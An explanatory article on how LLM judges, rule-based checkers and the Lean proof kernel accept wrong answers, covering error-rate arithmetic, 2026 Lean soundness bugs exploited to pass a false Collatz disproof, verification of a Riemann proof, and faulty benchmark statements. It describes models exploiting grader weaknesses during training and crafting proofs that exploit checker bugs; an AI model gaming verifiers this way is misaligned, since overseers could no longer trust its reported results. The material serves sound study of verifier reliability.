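# Language model graders and formal verification: where automated checkers are reliable and where they accept wrong answers

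## How the two kinds of checker work and how their errors are counted

Automated checkers are programs that decide whether a proof, a program or an answer from an AI system is correct. Language models produce these faster than people can read them, so developers leave much of the checking to software. Checkers are also used to train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the training method behind most open reasoning models, a checker scores each answer, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers that were rewarded. If the checker accepts wrong answers, training can produce more of them.

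Two kinds of checker do most automated checking. A *formal checker* applies fixed rules to code, a formula or a proof. Compilers, type checkers, solvers and proof assistants are all formal checkers. An *LLM judge* is a large language model prompted or trained to grade another system's output. Unit tests and the answer-matching scripts common in mathematics are closer to formal checkers because they also apply fixed rules, though to a program's behaviour or the last line of an answer.

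### One sorting function under each checker

Suppose a model is asked to "write a function that sorts a list of numbers", and it returns one that puts the numbers in ascending order but drops repeats, so [2, 1, 2] becomes [1, 2].

A compiler translates source code into a form the machine can run and rejects code that breaks the grammar of the language. A type checker, often part of the compiler, confirms that every operation receives the kind of value it requires. In this case, it confirms that the function takes a list of numbers and returns a list of numbers. The flawed function passes both checks, as would a function that always returned an empty list. Passing shows that the program is well formed and has no type errors, but not that it sorts correctly.

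Unit tests run the function on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones, so a pass shows only that the function handled those inputs correctly. If the chosen inputs are [3, 1, 2], [5] and the empty list, the flawed function passes again; one test list with a repeated number would have exposed it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, gives some idea of how many errors tests miss. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems, and when researchers expanded its tests eightyfold, measured pass rates fell by as much as 28.9%. On MBPP, a similar set, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that a longer suite rejected. On inspection, only about half of those programs were actually wrong, so a longer suite can also reject correct programs.

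A proof assistant, such as Lean, is software in which a person or a model writes a statement and a proof, and a small core program, the *kernel*, checks every step. For the sorting function somebody must first write a *specification*, the precise statement that the function has to satisfy. "The output is in ascending order" will not do, because the flawed function satisfies it, and so does the one that always returns an empty list. Adding "the output contains exactly the numbers that occur in the input" gets rid of the empty list but still lets the flawed function through, since 1 and 2 are indeed the numbers that occur in [2, 1, 2]. The specification has to count:

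> For every list *x*, the output is in ascending order, and every number occurs in the output exactly as many times as in *x*.

Now no proof exists for the flawed function. A proof for a correct function covers every list of every length, which no set of tests can do. But it doesn't cover anything the specification leaves out, such as running time, and it is of little use if the specification misses what the request meant. Even a kernel can contain a bug. Rejection is weaker evidence than acceptance here, because a correct function also fails the check if nobody has finished its proof.

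An LLM judge receives the request, the function as text, and grading instructions, and generates a verdict. It can't run the function unless its operators give it tools. Without further help, its verdict depends on whether it can work out a right answer itself. If it is given a *reference answer*, a known correct solution, it can compare the function with that. If it is given a *rubric*, a list of criteria, it decides separately whether the function meets each one, such as sorting in ascending order, keeping repeats, and handling an empty list. If the rubric's writer forgets the item about repeats, the flawed function earns full marks even if the judge makes no mistakes. In all these set-ups, acceptance is the judge's opinion and doesn't prove anything about the program, and the same judge may return a different verdict on a second run.

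Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, measured how much the reference answer matters. They collected 1,200 answers from six models to 160 business and finance questions and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions, had experts mark each answer, and then used five of the six models as judges. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two graders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce. With its own answer as the reference, GPT-4o's agreement with the experts on pairs of answers fell from 0.86 to 0.16 on questions that it could not answer. A reference written by a human restored much of the agreement. But judges also follow wrong references, and on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, its agreement with the experts was 0.69 with a human reference, 0.46 with none, and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one. Existing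 benchmarks can also contain wrong references. Of the 40 mathematics and reasoning references, which GPT-4 had written for an existing benchmark, 15 were wrong or rested on invalid reasoning.

### False positives, false negatives and precision

A checker can go wrong in two ways. A *false positive* is a wrong output that the checker accepts, and a *false negative* is a right output that it rejects. The rates need the correct denominators:

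- false positive rate = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs
- false negative rate = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs
- precision = right outputs accepted ÷ all outputs accepted

Counting a checker's errors also requires a definition of a correct answer. Gupta and Joshi point out that if an answer should rest on valid reasoning, accepting a correct final number reached through flawed steps is a false positive. If only the number matters, accepting it is correct.

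In studies of bug finders and code reviewers, these terms are used the other way round. A positive is a flagged defect, so a false positive is good code that was flagged, which is a false negative in the sense above. A bug finder that misses many bugs has a high false negative rate in those studies and a high false positive rate as a checker. From here on, a positive is always an accepted output, and figures from those studies are converted to match.

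Some papers report recall, which is one minus the false negative rate. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three rule-based checkers for mathematics, which extract the final answer from a response and compare it with a reference by fixed rules. On answers from a strong open model, all three had precision above 99%. Recall dropped to 78% on Skywork-OR1, a hard dataset, and below 60% on general science questions, which means false negative rates of 22% and more than 40%. The rules reject correct answers written in unexpected forms. Stronger models solve more complex problems and produce more such answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared one rule-based checker with 13 model-based ones on 168 items and concluded that a strong model-based checker matters most in training when the answers are hard to verify.

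Some sources use the same names for percentages with other denominators. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, 38.5% of which were correct. That figure is the share of rejections that were mistaken, whereas the false negative rate is the share of correct answers that were rejected. The false negative rate could be much higher or lower than 38.5%, depending on how many correct answers the checker accepted.

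### What the MATH-500 counts show

The same confusion affects a comparison of the two kinds of checker in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The paper tested a rule-based checker and an LLM judge on Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 52 right ones, while the LLM judge accepted 168 wrong answers and rejected 81 right ones.

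The paper prints an example of each error. One problem asks for the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ... + 99 − 100, which is −50. The model miscopied the sum and then produced empty answer boxes over and over, and the LLM judge accepted this. The other problem asks for the probability that exactly four of seven islands hold treasure if each does so with probability 1/5. The reference is 448/15625 and the model answered 0.028672, the same number in decimals. The rule-based checker rejected it because it expected a fraction. (So, as the published record shows, did the LLM judge.)

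Cai and colleagues divide all these counts by 500 and call the results marginal rates: 33.6% and 16.2% for the LLM judge, 0% and 10.4% for the rules. Gupta and Joshi repeat the percentages as false positives and false negatives, although they define the two rates as shares of the wrong answers and of the right answers. Under those definitions, the nonzero rates are higher. The paper does not give the number of right answers among the 500, but the counts are enough to calculate minimum rates. The judge accepted 168 wrong answers, so at most 332 were right. It rejected 81 right answers, so its false negative rate was at least 81/332, or 24%. Those 81 right answers leave at most 419 wrong ones, so its false positive rate was at least 168/419, or 40%. If the rule-based checker saw the same answers, its false negative rate was at least 52/332, or 16%.

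These two minimums for the judge cannot hold at once, and putting them together makes the picture starker. A standard summary of a checker, Youden's index, is

$$J = 1 - \text{false positive rate} - \text{false negative rate}.$$

A perfect checker has J = 1. At J = 0 the checker accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so its verdict carries no information about correctness. The LLM judge made 249 mistakes in 500 verdicts, about as many as random guessing would produce. It accepted 168 wrong answers and rejected 81 right ones, so its J is 1 − 168/W − 81/R, where W wrong and R right answers add up to 500. J is largest with about 295 wrong and 205 right answers, where it is still below 0.04. With that split, the judge would have accepted 60% of the right answers and 57% of the wrong ones.

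This result comes from one unnamed judge grading the output of one small model, some of it gibberish, which is too little evidence to conclude that LLM judges in general do no better than chance. In the same paper, Cai and colleagues report that TinyV, a small language model trained to check answers, accepted 93% of the right answers and 3% of the wrong ones among answers that a rule-based checker had already rejected. A checker's error rate depends on the material it grades, so a rate measured on one set of answers is a poor guide to its rate on a different kind.

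### Why the same judge looks good on easy tasks and bad on hard ones

Precision depends on one more thing, the share of right answers in the pile. Imagine a judge whose false positive rate really is 33.6% and whose false negative rate really is 16.2%, the figures from the survey taken at face value. It is a hypothetical judge, a good deal better than the one on MATH-500. Give it 1,000 answers to grade:

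| Right answers among the 1,000 | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84 | 302 | 22% |
| 300 | 251 | 235 | 52% |
| 900 | 754 | 34 | 96% |

Every row uses the same judge. On the easy task, 900 answers are right and only 100 are wrong, so the judge has few wrong answers to accept, and 96% of the answers it accepts are right. On the task with 300 right answers, nearly half of the answers it accepts are wrong.

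An acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the ratio of the judge's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, here 83.8% to 33.6%, or about 2.5. Odds of 3 to 7 become roughly even, and odds of 9 to 1 become about 22 to 1. The factor is the same in both cases, so the difference in precision comes from the share of answers that were right before judging. On the easy task, accepting every answer would give a precision of 90%, and the judge raises that to 96%.

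A developer who tries out a judge on easy questions and then uses it on hard ones will therefore find its precision lower, even if its error rates do not change. The judge's pass rates also make tasks look more alike than they are. It would accept 49% of answers on a task where 30% are right and 79% on a task where 90% are right. If both error rates are known, the measured pass rate can be corrected. A checker with no false positives would have 100% precision in every row. For example, a rule-based checker with no false positives and a false negative rate of 10.4% would accept 269 of 300 right answers and no wrong ones.

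In practice the error rates do change, usually for the worse. Gupta and Joshi report a study of a judge without reference answers whose false positive rate rose from 32% to 83% as the model that produced the answers became stronger, presumably because a strong model's mistakes look more like correct work. Its false negative rate was 49.0% on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest. Harder problems can therefore lower precision both because fewer answers are right and because the judge is less reliable.

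An average error rate also does not show which wrong answers get through. Gupta and Joshi separate random errors, which occur regardless of an answer's content, from systematic ones, which depend on some property of the response. When single symbols or stock openings were submitted in place of an answer, Llama-3-70B accepted them 80.6% of the time on average and GPT-4o 14.6%; both models are from 2024. A test on ordinary answers would not reveal this weakness, but a model can learn to exploit it during training. In one controlled experiment, researchers made a checker wrongly reward responses containing the word "python". The model trained with that checker ended with a success rate of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when a clean checker was used.

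### Agreement with human graders

Calculating these rates requires knowing which answers are right. For essays, medical advice or long financial answers, researchers usually rely on a human grader instead, and studies of LLM judges mostly report how often the judge and the human agree.

Raw agreement flatters a judge when most answers are right. If a human accepts 90% of answers and a judge accepts 90% at random, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa removes this effect:

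$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. The random judge gets a kappa of 0.

Kappa does not correct for the humans' own mistakes. If a human misjudges one answer in ten, a judge that is never wrong agrees with that human 90% of the time. A judge that also misjudges one answer in ten, independently of the human, agrees 82% of the time. A third judge that makes exactly the human's mistakes agrees 100% of the time, so it ranks above the perfect judge despite being wrong on one answer in ten. Disagreement among the humans is a warning sign of such mistakes. Two graders who each err independently on one answer in ten agree with each other only 82% of the time, and a judge's agreement with either of them means little without knowing how often the humans agree with each other.

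Experts often disagree about whether a response is correct, even when the question was designed to have a single answer. Krumdick and colleagues had three annotators mark every response. The annotators had a written reference solution and were told to fail any response with an error in any part. All three gave the same definite verdict on only 54% of the responses. Another 32% had one differing mark, and the remaining 14% had no consensus or a consensus of "not sure". The researchers reasonably left out that last group, which had no verdict to compare a judge with. The published agreement figures therefore cover only the 1,036 responses on which the experts reached a definite consensus. A judge in daily use also has to grade responses like the ones left out.

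Sometimes the standard used to count a judge's errors also comes from language models. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a weak judge applying medical rubrics had a false positive rate of 10.3% and a false negative rate of 6.8%, measured against a panel of leading models. These rates show how often the judge disagreed with the panel, and the panel's members may be less independent than their number suggests. Another study in the survey found that the errors of nine leading judges overlapped so much that together the judges were worth about two independent votes.

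## Two proofs accepted by Lean in 2026, one right and one wrong

On 25 July 2026 the computer scientist Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written in Lean with the help of AI. Collatz conjectured that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by three and add one when it is odd. Nobody has proved this, and extensive testing has found no exception. Lean's kernel accepted Kumar's disproof, and so did nanoda, a separate checker for Lean proofs that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. The disproof was invalid, but each program had a bug that caused it to accept the proof.

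Four months later, the kernel and nanoda both accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had found it with the company's model Claude. The proof is almost certainly correct, but after July, acceptance by both checkers was not enough to show that.

### What the kernel checks, and what it missed

In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a value of that type. For example, a proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that takes a proof of P and returns a proof of Q. When a longer proof uses that function, the kernel checks that the value passed to it is a proof of P. This is type checking. For the sorting function, type checking confirmed only that the input and output were lists. Lean's types can express whole theorems, so the same kind of check covers every step of a proof.

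People and models usually write short commands instead of writing such values out in full, and a part of Lean called the elaborator expands the commands. The elaborator is large and extensible, as Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* explains, while the kernel is small and checks only the expanded result. A bug in the elaborator does no lasting harm if the kernel rejects the bad proofs it produces, but a bug in the kernel may be a *soundness error*, which lets through a proof of a false statement. Any statement can be proved from a single contradiction.

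The kernel must also check definitions, because a malformed definition can itself introduce a contradiction. Many definitions in Lean are inductive, which means they list the ways to build an object. For example, a natural number is either zero or the successor of a natural number. In a nested definition, the new type appears inside another inductive type, as when a tree consists of a label and a list of smaller trees. Some types take a parameter, which for a list is the type of its elements. A parameter is phantom if it doesn't appear in any of the type's data.

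The kernel failed to check phantom parameters in nested definitions. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, described the bug in a postmortem that skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The kernel turns a nested definition into a simpler auxiliary one. Phantom parameters dropped out during that step, so the kernel never checked the arguments given for them. Nobody could have triggered the bug by accident in ordinary Lean code, because the elaborator checks the same arguments and catches the bad one. Triggering it required a metaprogram, a program that runs inside Lean and can pass definitions straight to the kernel. De Moura calls this an implementation bug because the rules of Lean's logic were correct and the kernel omitted a check they require.

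Nanoda did make that check, but because of an unrelated bug, it did not verify the name of a type in one kind of expression. Jeremy Chen had already reported this bug, and it was fixed a week before anyone reported the kernel's bug. But the disproof passed a week-old copy of nanoda, which accepted the expression that the kernel never inspected. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested instead that models had just become strong enough to find bugs of this kind.

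On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False", which no consistent system can prove, and reported it. The developers had a fix ready within an hour and released it the same day. Their release note, *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) in the Lean Language Reference, advised anyone who must guard against malicious proofs to update nanoda as well.

The kernel's error rate, like a language model judge's, depended on which proofs it was checking. Until the bug was fixed, the kernel accepted every proof built to exploit it, but the bug did not cause it to accept any wrong proof written in good faith.

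Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, responded with *Why is it all in the kernel?*, on the blog Machine Logic. He wrote that he was not gloating, since Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had soundness bugs too. His title's question is relevant because the bug was in Lean's handling of inductive definitions, which is part of its kernel. Isabelle's main logic builds these definitions from simpler principles outside the kernel, so a mistake in that code normally causes a definition to fail rather than a false theorem to be accepted. Years earlier, in an Isabelle mailing-list exchange with Schmalz and others, Paulson had said that he had never seen a soundness bug spoil a piece of work, but had seen many spoilt by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties. The Collatz episode is hardly a counterexample, because nobody had built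 anything on the disproof before Gopinathan analysed it.

### Other faults found in 2026

The Collatz bug was the second soundness error in a week. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers fixed it on 22 July in *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). That bug also allowed a proof of any statement, but only if a malicious metaprogram ran in the same process as the kernel. Such a metaprogram already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted, so the developers did not consider the bug a new danger.

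For proofs from an untrusted author, they recommend a tool called comparator, which compares the proved theorem with a trusted statement of it and checks an exported copy of the proof that the author's code cannot access. Hulin's bug did not affect comparator, but the Collatz bug did, because the faulty definition was part of the proof and was exported with it.

A Lean Language Reference entry for a later release lists several more soundness fixes. Using the same test, it separates bugs that needed a malicious program running alongside the kernel from bugs that survived export and could make comparator accept a wrong proof unless the user also ran an external checker such as nanoda. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI submitted an exploit for another kernel bug, and the developers added a test for it. Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that very few such bugs were found in many years of use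 before AI models became good at finding them.

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), published in September by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a different kind of fault. Lean can settle some statements by running compiled code, which is faster than having the kernel do the calculation, but the user must then trust the compiler. While using GPT-5.6 to try out a new method of code review, Trail of Bits found a text-handling function whose compiled version gave a different result from its logical definition in one extreme case. The two results contradict each other, and from that contradiction the company derived Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

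The kernel was not at fault. Lean records reliance on compiled code as an extra axiom, which appeared when Trail of Bits listed the axioms the theorem depended on. The developers merged a first fix about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days. The fault affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, the version that Alpöge's proof uses.

### The checks on the Riemann proof

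The Riemann zeta function is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/3<sup>*s*</sup> + … for complex numbers *s* with real part above 1, and mathematicians extend it to every other complex number except 1. Its zeros, the values of *s* where the function equals zero, determine how the prime numbers are distributed. Some zeros are at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the others have real part 1/2.

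On 20 November Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 modules, with a four-page note instead of a conventional paper. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he admitted in the note that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and he relied on the Lean code to settle any doubt. Nobody could have judged the proof by reading it.

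Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on the Xena blog, explaining how to interpret such claims. He wrote it after OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45% of them with some Lean code. He advised that AI-generated Lean code carries an important signal, but only after some tests, which in many cases nobody had yet run systematically on the OpenAI papers. He asked whether the formal statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean.

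On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities declared in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all four criteria were met. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems. The most detailed record is a log by Andrew Sutherland of MIT, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Others can repeat his checks, which matters because he ran them with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. He published the files, the commands and the fingerprints needed to confirm that a copy is identical.

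Sutherland first recompiled the source, and all 175,187 modules compiled without an error. Dozens of other people reported the same result and obtained the same exported proof. Recompiling rules out missing files and compiled files that do not match the published source. Sutherland also compared the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies, and they matched byte for byte, so nobody had altered a definition in the library. But compiling without errors proves little by itself, because Lean accepts the placeholder `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and a file full of these placeholders compiles with only warnings.

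Next, a separate program called leanchecker reran the library's stored definitions and proofs through the kernel, without running any of the author's code. This matters because a library's metaprograms run alongside the kernel while Lean compiles it, and a malicious one could interfere with the result. Every module passed. This check removes the danger behind Hulin's bug, but not the one behind Kumar's disproof, which would have passed a replay in the same faulty kernel.

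To guard against bugs in the kernel, Sutherland also ran the proof through checkers that other people had written. He exported it as a file of about 62 gigabytes that contains only data. Nanoda accepted the file in just under 28 minutes, and con-leche, a newer checker, accepted it in a little over three minutes. A third checker, lean4lean, accepted all the compiled modules, although five first hit its default step limit and passed only after Sutherland raised it. He had finished all of this by 22:00 UTC on the day of the release.

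The copies of con-leche and its sister program con-ron that came with the latest Lean release gave no verdict, because they did not support one type definition in the proof. The newer con-leche did support it, and a day later the communities listed con-ron among the checkers that had accepted the proof. They also listed the official kernel as having checked the exported file. In Sutherland's log, that run, which can use only one processor thread, was still running on 22 November, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026). Presumably the communities relied on somebody else's run.

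Sutherland also listed the axioms, the statements that the proof takes for granted. Lean can trace every axiom on which a theorem depends, directly or through other theorems. The five main theorems in Alpöge's library depend on three, all of them standard in Lean:

- two statements that imply each other count as equal;
- one can pick an element from any collection that is not empty;
- one can treat related objects as equal by grouping them together.

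The list would include a fourth axiom if the proof assumed the Riemann hypothesis or something equally hard, or if any of its 17 million lines contained a `sorry`, a placeholder that Lean records as an axiom. Alpöge's version of Lean contained the fault that Trail of Bits had found, but the list also shows that the proof did not use it, because relying on compiled code would have added an entry.

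On 29 November the organisation Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to a wider family of functions. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that an independent check found that the code compiles and uses three declared outside axioms. These stand for theorems in the published literature, and the proof remains conditional until somebody confirms that they match those theorems exactly. A proof's list of axioms shows assumptions like these, but it doesn't show whether the proof relies on a kernel bug. The Collatz bug could get past comparator, which also checks axioms.

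The last check compared the theorem Alpöge proved with Mathlib's existing definition of the Riemann hypothesis. A theorem named `riemannHypothesis` could state anything, and a changed definition would be easy to miss in 17 million lines. So community members wrote a short challenge file that imports only Mathlib and states the theorem without a proof. Comparator and a separate comparison mode in con-leche then compared this file with Alpöge's library, including the definitions the statement depends on, and both found that the theorems matched. Con-leche confirmed all five main theorems in this way, including the corresponding result for Dirichlet L-functions, which generalize the zeta function.

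That leaves the question of whether Mathlib's definition means what Riemann meant, which no kernel can answer. Here the definition is short enough to read:

$$\text{for every complex } s:\quad \zeta(s)=0,\ \ s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\},\ \ s\neq 1\ \ \Longrightarrow\ \ \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12 .$$

The condition *s* ≠ 1 is there because a Lean function must return a value everywhere, even at *s* = 1, where the zeta function has none. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll described the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), more than a year before anyone had a proof to match against it, and the communities say that experts in Lean and number theory have vetted it carefully. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, Sutherland also tested the statement's meaning by checking whether the proof could be used to derive other statements known to be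 equivalent to the hypothesis.

### How much several checkers add

The usual argument for using several checkers is that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. Understanding AI wrote that Alpöge's proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at the same time. But one invalid proof had passed two checkers in July.

If two checkers each wrongly accept one invalid proof in 1,000, and their errors are independent, only one invalid proof in a million gets past both. This estimate applies to proofs that are invalid by accident, but someone who knows of a bug in each checker can build a proof that gets past both every time. The July disproof was built this way, so it shows that two checkers are a weak defence against a determined author or a model that searches for bugs, but not that honest mistakes often pass both.

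The wrong proof also needed an outdated copy of nanoda to pass. De Moura concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, as long as users keep both programs up to date. A published proof also can't be changed to suit later checkers. If Alpöge's library did depend on a hidden bug, it would stop passing once somebody fixed that bug, and anyone can run the exported file through newer versions of the checkers.

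The number of checkers is a poor measure of how independent they are. Nine leading LLM judges provided about as much information as two independent judges, and proof checkers can share code or input. The Collatz bug affected lean4lean as well as the official kernel because lean4lean's author had carried over the official kernel's handling of inductive definitions. Con-ron is a translation of con-leche. Nanoda, con-leche and con-ron all read the same exported file, so a fault in the export program could in principle make all three give wrong results. Leanchecker and lean4lean read the compiled modules instead.

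Unlike ordinary checkers, con-leche comes with a formal proof of its code's consistency, which de Moura (2026) describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, so it cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory itself contains one. That rules out programming mistakes like the one in July. It also addresses the worry that the rules of Lean's logic might be inconsistent. Adding more ordinary checkers could not settle that worry, because every checker that correctly applied inconsistent rules would accept false theorems.

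The guarantee covers con-leche's code, but not the compiler and runtime it depends on. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler and runtime, and used a verification tool to prove that the translation, called con-ron, follows the original checking algorithm. The same bug is very unlikely to be present in both compilers or both runtimes.

These checks are awkwardly circular. Claude wrote con-leche and its consistency proof, under Breitner's close supervision, and con-leche checked Claude's Riemann proof. The consistency proof was in turn checked by the official Lean kernel, which failed in July. For the Riemann proof to be wrong, however, a single argument would have to exploit a flaw in con-leche that its consistency proof wrongly rules out or does not cover, a bug in the official kernel, and a bug in nanoda, which Claude did not write. Breitner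 adds that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless somebody had asked it to. That is only one developer's experience, but he is well placed to notice such attempts.

Better evidence came on 25 November, when Luke Sernau of Anthropic, working with colleagues and Claude, published a 76,000-line version of the proof, 99.6% shorter than the original, and a more readable version of about 300,000 lines. Root.cz reports that the short version keeps the five main theorems and has also passed independent checks. A trick hidden in the original 17 million lines would have had to survive that cut, and specialists can search the shorter text for it. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has since explained the basic argument in 15 steps. By the start of December, critics had raised points of terminology and technique, but nobody had documented an error that would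 overturn the proof.

Sutherland put the chance that something is wrong at approximately zero, Xataka reports, and that seems fair. Human referees have rarely been as certain. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres. A panel of twelve referees spent four years on it and was 99% certain it was correct. Mathematicians are also still working through a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and shared with some of them months before Alpöge's release.

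### Understanding the proof, and the Clay prize

The checks establish that the theorem is true but don't explain why. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, said in HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis* that the computer checks proofs far more strictly than he does, so he will very probably accept a proof that it accepts, but that he still has to work to understand it. Two expositions in ordinary mathematical language have appeared, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages. AI wrote much of both, and no independent human has yet reviewed either in full.

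The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has not decided whether to award the prize to Alpöge. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules date from "a pre-AI era" and that any award will have to wait until formal verification is complete, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). On 22 November the institute's website still listed the problem as unsolved. According to unwire.hk's summary of the rules, a solution must be published in a qualifying outlet, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. Alpöge at first released only the Lean code and planned to write up the argument later, so under the present rules the institute could not award the prize before the end of 2028.

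## Correct proofs of the wrong statement: an audit of Lean benchmarks

Alpöge's theorem was easy to compare with the Riemann hypothesis because Mathlib already had a short definition of the hypothesis that specialists had vetted. Most formal statements get far less attention. Typically a language model translates a problem from ordinary mathematics into Lean, a step called autoformalization, and somebody confirms that the result compiles. Any proof then proves the statement the model wrote, and the kernel cannot compare that statement with the original problem.

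Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, illustrate the danger with the extreme value theorem, which says that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. A faithful translation is "there is an *x* in the set such that *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*) for every *y* in the set", with the added condition that the set is not empty. The English sentence leaves that condition unstated, but the theorem is false without it. If a model swaps the two quantifiers, it gets "for every *y* in the set there is an *x* in the set such that *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*)", which is true of any function because *x* can be *y* itself. All three versions compile, and both the faithful version and the swapped one have correct proofs.

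Unfaithful statements are a particular problem in benchmarks, the problem sets that researchers use to compare provers (models that write formal proofs). A prover scores a point whenever Lean accepts its proof of a benchmark statement, so a fault in the statement becomes a fault in the score. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five widely used Lean benchmarks:

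- miniF2F, with 488 olympiad-level problems;
- ProofNet, with 371 undergraduate textbook exercises;
- FormalMath, with 5,560 problems from school to undergraduate level;
- CombiBench, with 100 problems in combinatorics;
- ProverBench, with 325 problems, mostly from textbooks and tutorials.

### Three faults in the statements

**A missing hypothesis.** One olympiad problem in CombiBench gives 997 points in a plane, marks the midpoint of every pair in red, and asks for a proof that there are at least 1,991 red points. The original Lean version was

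```
theorem apmo_1991_p2 (points : Fin 997 → ℝ × ℝ) :
  (red_points points).card ≥ 1991
```

The first line introduces a list of 997 points without requiring them to be different, and the second is the claim about the number of red ones. If all 997 are in the same place, there is only one red point, so the theorem is false and no prover can prove it. The benchmark's developers later added the missing condition and corrected the definition of a red point, which had counted every point as the midpoint between itself and itself.

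**Subtraction that stops at zero.** Another problem defines a quantity *P* = *t*² − 12*t* + 180 for the days *t* = 1 to 6 and asks when *P* equals 160. The answer is day 2, because 4 − 24 + 180 = 160. Slightly simplified, the Lean version is

```
theorem u_math_684 (t : ℕ) (ht : 1 ≤ t ∧ t ≤ 6) :
  t^2 - 12*t + 180 = 160 ↔ t = 2
```

The symbol ℕ makes *t* a natural number, which cannot be negative. Lean therefore computes 4 − 24 as 0, and *P* equals 180 on every day, including day 2. The theorem is false, although a mathematician reading it would see nothing wrong. Declaring *t* an integer would fix it.

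Lean has many conventions of this kind. Dividing by zero gives 0, and so does taking the square root of a negative number. Division of natural numbers drops the remainder. The smallest whole number *n* with 1/2 < *n*/9 is 5, but with natural-number division, 1/2 is 0 and the smallest *n* is 9.

**Contradictory hypotheses.** A third problem, from an earlier version of CombiBench, concerns an infinite repeating word in the letters *a* and *b* whose shortest period is *N*. To express "shortest", the translation included the condition

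```
∀ N' < N, ¬ Function.Periodic W N'
```

which means that no number below *N* is a period of the word *W*. But zero is below *N*, and Lean counts zero as a period of every word, since moving a word by zero places leaves it unchanged. No word can satisfy the condition, so the theorem is about nothing. One model proved it in a few lines by deriving the contradiction, without doing any combinatorics. The kernel was right to accept this proof. The translation should have excluded zero.

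### What the 4,833 findings count

Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched for such faults with programs that apply fixed rules to each statement. For each subtraction *a* − *b* of natural numbers, one program tries to prove from the theorem's hypotheses that *b* is no larger than *a*, and reports a finding if it can't. Others look for divisions by a number that might be zero, search for counterexamples among small values, or try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses.

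They ran the programs on 13 variants of the five benchmarks, 10,318 problems in all, and got 4,833 findings. Most findings are warnings about something that could go wrong, and one statement can produce several, so dividing findings by problems does not give the share of faulty problems. The largest group, 1,518 findings, concerns possible division by zero. When the researchers checked 55 warnings from ProverBench by hand, 42 were real and 13 were false alarms, mostly because the statement ruled out the dangerous case in a way that the program did not recognise.

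The variants also overlap. Seven of the 13 are versions of miniF2F. Two of those seven contain the same statements in different splits, so each of their 74 findings counts twice. A smaller selection from FormalMath counts as a separate variant, although all its problems are also in the full set.

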